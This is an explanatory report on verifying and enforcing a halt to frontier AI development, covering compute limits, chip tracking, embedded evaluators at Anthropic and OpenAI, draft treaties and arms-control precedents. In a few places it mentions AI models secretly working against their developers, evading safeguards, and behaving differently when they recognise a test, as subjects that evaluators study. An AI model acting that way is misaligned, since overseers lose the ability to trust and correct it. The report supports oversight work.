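A developer could also use a nearly finished model for research before declaring its training complete, or release many small improvements, none of which counts as a significant advance. Because of the second loophole, a speed limit needs a measure of capability too, so that somebody can decide which models are new enough to trigger the limit.

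## Checking that others have stopped

A developer or government that accepts a limit will want evidence that the others are keeping to it. Verification means the ways of getting that evidence, and it has to be fast as well as accurate. The time available is the breakout time: how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach the thing it forbids. The other parties have to discover the violation and stop it before then:

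time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

An inspector who finds a forbidden model a week after its training ended has done accurate work, but too late to prevent anything.

### How small a site inspectors must find

Breakout time depends heavily on the number of chips. Suppose that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in a real training run. With n chips, a run of C FLOP takes

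t = C / (n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

At the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the times are:

| Chips | Electrical power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Can satellites pick out the building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Often not |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | No |
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | No |

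The last column follows *How to Catch a GPU* and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at about 16 H100s, and the bottom row shows why they can ignore anything smaller.

Turning the formula round gives the size of site that inspectors must know about in advance. If they need 90 days (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) to discover a violation and stop it, then

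n = 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 320 chips

Any larger site could finish its run before anyone intervened, so inspectors would have to find it before it started. Satellites can reliably detect only sites about thirty times as large. A higher limit is much easier to verify. Two of the other proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would forbid only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing a run of that size in the same 90 days would take 320,000 chips, which use as much electricity as a city. However, the higher limit would let developers lawfully train far more capable models.

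A violator that crossed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not immediately have a dangerous AI. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute, so the real breakout time to superintelligence is longer than the times in the table. But this margin shrinks as training methods improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, in two years 16 chips could match the result of today's 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 50 days. A violator might also start from a frontier model it already has. Scher and colleagues would therefore limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand chips would reach in three days.

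### What each method can observe

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Secrets it may expose | Does it exist in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and supply-chain tracking | Where new chips go | Chips sold before tracking began | Customers and quantities | Few enough factories to watch, but no international registry |
| Declarations and inspections | Declared sites, and whether their chips are on | Undeclared sites | Locations and capacity | Familiar from arms control, but no international inspectorate for AI |
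| Satellites and power records | Large buildings and their electricity use | Small sites, and what the chips compute | Little from satellites, industrial activity from power records | Yes |
| Mechanisms in or beside chips | What the chips are doing | Chips without the mechanism | Possibly models, data and code | Basic security features only |
| Checks of training records | Whether a declared run happened as described | Undeclared runs | Possibly models, data and code | At the research stage |
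| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | What people know | Small projects with loyal staff | Anything people know | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | One developer's models, records and staff | Anything outside their access, and all other developers | Commercial and security secrets | Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Chips, sites and electricity

Tracking new chips is the most promising place to start. Scher (2025) estimated in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make all the processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes that they follow each chip through testing and packaging until it is installed at a monitored site. Governments would halt production at any factory the inspectors could not track.

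Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for a thousand sites of a thousand chips each. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 percent of the chips. The problem should shrink as old chips fail or become obsolete, but too slowly to help a halt that begins next year.

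Governments could require owners to declare their chips. Scher expects most companies to obey such a law, because even eight H100s cost $200,000 to $300,000 and few private individuals own that many. But China and the United States would each want to know whether the other was enforcing the law. Scher and colleagues therefore propose gathering chips into monitored facilities and allowing challenge inspections, in which one country asks inspectors to visit a suspicious site in another.

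The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a lighter system that would rely on cloud providers. Developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would confirm the notification before renting out the chips. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. The system would work better for OpenAI, which rents its chips, than for Google, which would be checking itself.

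A complete halt would be easier to inspect than a cap, because inspectors can confirm that the chips have no power. Under a cap, some chips keep running, so inspectors must find out what the chips are computing. But switching everything off would also end the services people already use.

Governments can start looking for undeclared sites with satellite images, which they can take without anyone's permission. An automatic classifier cited in *How to Catch a GPU* recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The classifier used public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. If the owner is trying to hide a site, *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out that it would escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

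If utilities cooperate, electricity records can help inspectors decide where to look, but they are less useful for proving a violation. AI training uses a lot of power at a steady rate, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds climate simulation and financial modelling to the list, and notes that no published study reports how often a power-based test for AI training raises a false alarm. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, so a test that wrongly flagged even 1 percent of them would send inspectors to 100 to 300 sites unnecessarily.

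### Checking what the chips compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to collect evidence of how hardware is used. Some chips already have security features that could be extended to log the chips' activity, and a confidential analysis could then compare the log with the owner's declaration. Inspectors could instead attach devices that copy the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure physical signals such as power use.

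Features inside the chip would give the most detail but are the hardest to secure. The inspected state keeps the chips in its own buildings and may distrust the company that made them. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, protects data and code while the chip processes them. An evaluator could use it to test a developer's model without seeing the model or revealing the test to the developer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this protection would hold against every government. External devices avoid some of the difficulty because both sides can examine them beforehand and engineers can add them to existing chips.

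A simpler approach is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, the groups must constantly exchange their adjustments to the model, while serving users requires much less communication. Scher explains that slow connections would therefore make large-scale training very inefficient while allowing ordinary use to continue. The rule would have to change if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

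In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme for checking training records. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would use them to check that the declared training produced those snapshots. Supply-chain tracking would ensure that nobody built up a large stock of chips outside the scheme.

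Inspectors would not have to repeat the whole run. They could pick short stretches at random, rerun them and compare the results. If a fraction f of the stretches is false, the probability of finding at least one false stretch in k checks is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 percent of the stretches were false, checking 60 at random would find at least one false stretch about 95 percent of the time. If the run had 10,000 stretches, those checks would take 0.6 percent of the original compute. However, the inspectors would need chips that both sides trust and would have to allow for small differences that can arise when a computer repeats a calculation.

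This shows that a declared run is genuine, but the chips might also have done undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would add up the compute in all the declared work and compare it with the total estimated from the sensors. At the scale of today's data centres, that requires great precision. A hundred thousand chips do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so a measurement error of 1 percent is as large as a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

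### How ready the technology is

Research on verification has grown quickly since Shavit's paper, but most of it describes things nobody has built. Scher and Lisa Thiergart catalogued up to a hundred measures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In a talk that August, Scher called work on checking chip use "early stage research" and said researchers were not sure which approach to take.

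Baker and colleagues sort more than twenty mechanisms into six largely independent layers: chip features, network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the ones that depend on hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

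Their study covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand chips running for 90 days do about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times the limit that Scher and colleagues want. Even if the six layers were finished, they might not be able to verify that limit.

The experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree about whether it is possible to build verification hardware that rival states could trust. Some think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and others think it can't be done. The board expected sophisticated on-chip methods to take a few years to develop and install, and recommended starting with self-reporting and tamper-resistant electronic records. Even on the optimistic estimate, hardware verification would be ready in 2027 only if funding had started in 2025.

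Engineers are still proposing new designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips. The recording would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would need further methods to decide whether that use broke the rules. Governments could reach a verifiable agreement sooner by choosing a limit that existing methods can check, such as a high compute cap or a complete shutdown of certain sites.

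### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can reveal what hardware cannot. Suppose that everyone on a secret project independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. With 200 people, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

With ten people it is about 10 percent. Colleagues influence each other, so the real figures could be very different, but a secret is clearly harder to keep when more people know it. As AI agents take over more of the work, a project needs fewer people, so fewer might report it.

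Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, because they are relatively simple and have precedents. They propose limiting reports to violations and keeping them from the public, which protects trade secrets. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other country's consent, but may be unable to share it without revealing how they got it.

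These methods matter most for a ban on research, which Scher admits "looks pretty hard" to verify. Developing a better algorithm may take only a few chips, so there is no large building to photograph or unusual electricity use to detect.

### Embedded evaluators and the example of banks

Amodei calls embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access, the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down, and compares them to bank supervisors. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest national banks. The examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers.

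Bank supervision can still fail when supervisors respond too slowly. Federal Reserve supervisors had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but did not make the bank fix them soon enough. Karpf pointed out that evaluators at an AI developer cannot call on government penalties. They also depend on the company for access.

Embedded evaluators have an advantage over evaluators who test only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every model its staff use.

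### What the developers promised and delivered

Amodei wants the evaluators to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Altman called the plan a "great idea" and promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations, soon set out what such a scheme would need to be credible. Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. The evaluators should control what they publish and disclose the terms of their access. The signatories also want each developer to have evaluators from several organisations, and want those organisations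 to say where they disagree.

On 18 September, the day that letter appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the company's first embedded evaluator since Amodei's promise. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for access or reporting and no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

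METR looks more independent because it is a nonprofit. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the six-member team's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that it can require the team to remove certain sensitive information.

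The arrangement had its first major test in November, with METR's study of AI's role in Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, but METR could list what it was and was not able to discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. That may be enough for a public warning, but a rival government deciding whether to halt its own development would probably want more evidence.

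OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a particular task:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
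- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Apollo has a team of six for four months, with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

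Transluce did secure some protections. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily deter employees from reporting wrongdoing. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

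Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

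### Whether the evaluators are independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published four days after Amodei's essay, argues that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

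The ties are a conflict of interest, but they are hard to avoid in a small field where most people able to judge a frontier model know each other. METR's November study is evidence in its favour, because it alarmed people and led to calls for new regulation. The evidence is modest, since Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was speeding up its research. A better test would be a finding that embarrassed the company or cost it money.

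Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is more troubling, because it is a problem even if the evaluators are honest. A law could fix this by giving evaluators a right of access and paying them from a common fund, so that no developer could dismiss them for an unwelcome report. Until then, a developer that dismissed its evaluators would at least alert others that something might be wrong.

Embedded evaluators could already settle some disputes about voluntary pauses, such as whether Anthropic gave up any computing time when it delayed its next pretraining run. Anthropic says it shares sensitive information about compute and training with its evaluators, so METR might be able to find out. But nobody has announced that this is part of METR's job, and OpenAI's four assessments cover alignment and safeguards rather than whether training has stopped.

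Evaluators who verify a halt would also have to report faster than they do now. A thousand chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. To enforce a halt, evaluators would need permission to report a forbidden run the day they found it, and someone outside the company would need the power to stop the run.

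## International agreements to halt development

An evaluator who finds a forbidden training run in another country can publicize it, but only governments can stop it. A treaty would have to specify which runs it forbids, who decides whether a state has broken the rules, and how other states may respond. Scher and colleagues have made the most complete attempt, drafting an agreement article by article in the language of nuclear arms control. They offer it as an example to negotiate from and describe many of its numbers as guesses.

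### A coalition led by two rivals

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would set policy and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, an agency of inspectors and engineers. In an emergency, the head could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

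Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge because they are furthest ahead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and no others did, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect most other states to join because members could buy AI chips and non-members could not. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, is a special case because few governments recognise it as a state. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it could accept chip inspections in the same way.

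Council decisions, including those on challenge inspections, need the consent of both members, so China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could veto one of an American site. Scher and colleagues borrow the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote against it. Even with that rule, members went more than 25 years without requesting a single challenge inspection. Under the AI draft, both powers would still have their own intelligence services and would receive everything the technical body learned, which would reduce the damage from a veto. A refusal would also look suspicious, but an inspection would provide much better evidence.

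### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, after the developer has disclosed its code and data |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
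| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so people could go on using them.

The middle band would affect far more developers than the prohibition. A thousand H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about seven hours, so a start-up or a well-equipped university would need both Chinese and American approval for a one-day training run. The inspectors could not take data away. They would allow only training methods from an approved list, and a new method would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

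Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but with inspectors on site. If the inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The deadline looks optimistic, given that investigators might be unable to trace about a million existing chips.

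Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal. The ban is this broad because a single idea can make a compute limit ineffective. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

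The number of people to watch depends on whom governments choose to include. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Some researchers would lose their jobs and might be tempted to work in secret. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid its weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and the coalition could do the same for AI researchers. Paying a few thousand people well would cost very little compared with what the industry spends on chips.

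### Violations, withdrawal and the end of the halt

A member that broke the rules would first face a dispute procedure, then diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If it persisted, other members could take what the draft treaty calls "protective actions", which might include disabling its chips. Keeping the chips in known locations would make them easier to disable, and the council might also be able to switch them off remotely. But if the violator were the United States or China, it would not consent to a council decision against itself. The other country would then have to act alone, much as it would without a treaty, but with better information.

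The draft also tries to make leaving unattractive. A state that left would, like any other non-member, be barred from running large groups of AI chips without supervision, so it could hardly keep its data centres without a confrontation. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins, builds chip factories and then leaves, because a factory can produce chips for many years, while a chip lasts only a few. They would therefore require the council's consent for any sale of chipmaking equipment, even between members, and let the council cap annual chip production. The obvious precedent is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

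The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting it include:

- a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems
- agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

The proposed agreement is a pause rather than a ban, but Scher and colleagues leave the details open. Both council members must agree to raise the compute limit permanently, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. A government that wanted to resume development might then prefer to leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that somebody is cheating and the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

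### What the draft's authors concede

Scher and colleagues say neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to anything like this. They would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political support grew. They accept that military data centres would need lighter inspections than commercial ones to protect secrets. Other members may find this unfair, and the military sites would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

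A more serious limitation is that the draft controls the training of new models but does much less to control the use of existing ones. Scher and colleagues thought this was enough in August 2025 because the models available then did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. They warned that once models could do this, governments would need far more invasive controls, and monitoring might become impossible.

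That point may already have passed. METR did a special study of AI's role in Anthropic's research in 2026, and the companies' leaders now worry about models improving their successors. A coalition that began work in 2027 would have to control what existing models do as well as stop new training. It could switch off the data centres that run the strongest models, which is easy to verify but expensive. Or it could try to distinguish ordinary programming from AI research, which looks much harder.

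### Two other treaty designs

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a treaty that would ban training AI models with more than a fixed amount of compute and commit members to negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this and other proposals, then suggests a "conditional" treaty that would let development continue until auditors found the risk unacceptable.

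| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and Wasil | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the treaty restricts | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Training above 10²¹ FLOP | Development above a compute threshold, which requires audits |
| Who oversees it | The United States and China, with a technical agency | Member states, with an agency to follow | A network of national AI safety institutes |
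| What triggers a stop | Crossing the limit, or worrying behaviour in a monitored run | Crossing the limit | An audit that finds unacceptable risk |
| How the stop could end | Both powers agree that the conditions are met | Members raise the limit at a yearly review | The institutes find the risk acceptable |

Miotti and Wasil's limit is a thousand times lower than Scher and colleagues' prohibition. A single H100 could reach it in about a month, so inspectors would have to monitor individual chips rather than data centres. The limit is close to the estimated compute used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A limit this low leaves a wide margin for improvements in training methods, but nobody could enforce it with the enforcement methods available in 2026. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes a much higher limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which a thousand H100s would take more than nine months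 to reach.

Countries would give up much less under the conditional treaty, because nothing has to stop on the first day. Many countries also already have AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, which the network could build on. The institutes would examine a developer's models, its security against theft and how it makes decisions.

Its weakness is the audits because, according to Scholefield and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. The British institute has said it cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about what to do in the meantime. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests whose results would convince any politician, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that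 a model is safe.

The burden of proof matters even more in a treaty than in a company's own tests. If auditors must prove that a system is dangerous, rival governments will disagree about most ambiguous results. If developers must prove that it is safe and nobody knows how, the conditional treaty becomes a general halt above its threshold, even if governments signed it expecting audits. Negotiators would therefore have to settle who bears the burden before they signed, although leaving it vague might make signing easier.

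### States that stay outside

A halt that binds only members would leave non-members free to continue. Scher and colleagues propose cutting off non-members' supply of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and letting the coalition control exports of other advanced chips. Non-members might still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors could see how the chips were used. The proposal also includes visa bans and economic sanctions to put pressure on non-members.

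These measures work better against the frontier than against the draft's own limit. Take a non-member that already has 10,000 H100s and can get no more. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, before sanctions had any effect. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take

10²⁷ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds

or about eight years, by which time many of the chips would have failed. Denying chips can therefore keep a small country from catching up by brute force, at least while training methods stay much the same. It would do little against China, which makes chips of its own and already lives with American export controls. This is one reason why nearly every serious proposal has China as a founder rather than a target.

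If denial and sanctions failed, Scher and colleagues would let members disrupt the project by other means. They do not want this to be the normal way to enforce the agreement, but they argue that a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so members cannot tolerate even one exception. By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted even though four nuclear-armed states are outside it.

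### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who later became head of AI at Meta. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive advantage. It would spy on the project, then tamper with training runs, attack the power supply or the computers, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

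The idea's main attraction is that it needs no treaty and little trust. To make it less dangerous, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments spell out what they would attack and how, build large data centres far from cities, and keep ordinary uses of AI off the list of targets.

Whether the threat is believable depends on how the attacker sees the risks. Suppose sabotage has a probability s of stopping the project and w of starting a war. Let r be the probability that the project, if nobody interferes, ends in a disaster for the attacker, and suppose that the attacker considers war equally bad. Sabotage then makes sense if

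s × r > w

If s is 50 percent and r is 10 percent, the attacker should act only if the chance of war is below 5 percent. If r is 60 percent instead, it could accept a chance of war of up to 30 percent. A government that publicly says AI is almost harmless will struggle to convince anyone that it would risk a war over a data centre, unless it fears being dominated by whoever develops advanced AI first.

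This arithmetic also shows how deterrence could fail. In the Cold War, retaliation would have followed an unmistakable nuclear attack. An attacker who wants to stop an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, on incomplete intelligence about how close it is. If two governments estimate r differently, one may bomb the other even though both believe they are acting sensibly. The target might also mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger one, or strike first because it expects an attack.

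Sabotage can also drive a project into hiding. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons programme in secret. An AI developer would have similar reasons to spread its chips over small sites and keep copies of its model weights where they would survive the bombing of a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly answer that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it, and that clear warnings are safer than surprises. But their argument also supports inspections, because a government that can check a rival's data centres is less likely to attack one by mistake.

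### What made earlier agreements hold

States and scientists have agreed to give up dangerous technologies before. Scher and colleagues use these precedents to show that the provisions of their draft agreement are possible, but they add that the precedents do not prove the provisions would work. Earlier agreements worked best when cheating was easy to detect and the parties gave up little by complying.

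In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines. The field was small, most of its scientists depended on public grants, and they gained little from a forbidden result that they could not publish. The moratorium was also easy to accept because it lasted only months, left most of biology alone, and came when the biotechnology industry barely existed. AI developers, by contrast, can profit from research without publishing it, and their investors expect returns.

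The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where radioactive debris or other signals would reveal them. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect. This also meant that signatories gave up little, and the United States carried out most of its tests after signing. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the development of warheads. Similarly, a cap on pretraining would leave AI developers free to improve their models through reinforcement learning.

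A later treaty is an even closer parallel to a compute limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test anything above 150 kilotons underground. Each could measure the other's explosions only from a distance, using seismic waves, and for years the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Many seismologists thought the Americans were overestimating the explosions, because the rock under the main Soviet site carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other measure a test on site, and the treaty came into force two years later. A dispute over whether a training run used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily last for years too, so negotiators should agree on the measuring equipment before they negotiate the limit.

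The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers because each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. It did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted more of them to each missile. In 1987 the two countries agreed to abolish a whole class of intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Each side could accept the loss because it kept other missiles that could reach the same targets. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

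A comparison with missiles shows why the draft proposes keeping chips in declared buildings. Satellites can find large data centres, just as they can find missile silos. But they cannot show which model is training inside, and neither country has an alternative to frontier AI that it considers just as good.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspections. The United States had already given up its programme and lost little by doing so, because it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The same fermenters and freezers can be used to produce weapons or vaccines, so satellite photographs could not prove that a site was making weapons. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people,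 Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

This is the most discouraging precedent for a ban on AI research, which is also easy to hide and has many legitimate uses. It is also a reason not to expect too much of whistleblowers. If each of 30,000 people had a 1 percent chance of speaking out, somebody would have done so almost at once, so the chance in a police state was evidently far lower.

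The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy ozone, and conditions favoured it in almost every way. The few companies that made the chemicals could sell substitutes instead, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join. The MIRI draft would use access to chips in the same way. Cheating could be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

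Frontier AI has a concentrated supply chain but no substitute. A halt would be a smaller sacrifice if existing models could provide most of the benefits people want from new ones, and a larger one if each new generation seemed likely to cure diseases or win wars. Most governments and investors currently expect a great deal from the next generation.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but they had not agreed to limit it. On 20 September, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. He excluded chip export controls from the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication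 channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. The two announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

Eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A hotline is also useful only if somebody answers, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. But Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in June 1963 and signed the nuclear test ban that August. Warnings about incidents would give the United States and China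 some practice in sharing bad news, which any inspection system would need.

Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could eventually help them agree on which test results count as dangerous. The difficulty of agreeing on this makes a conditional treaty hard to write.

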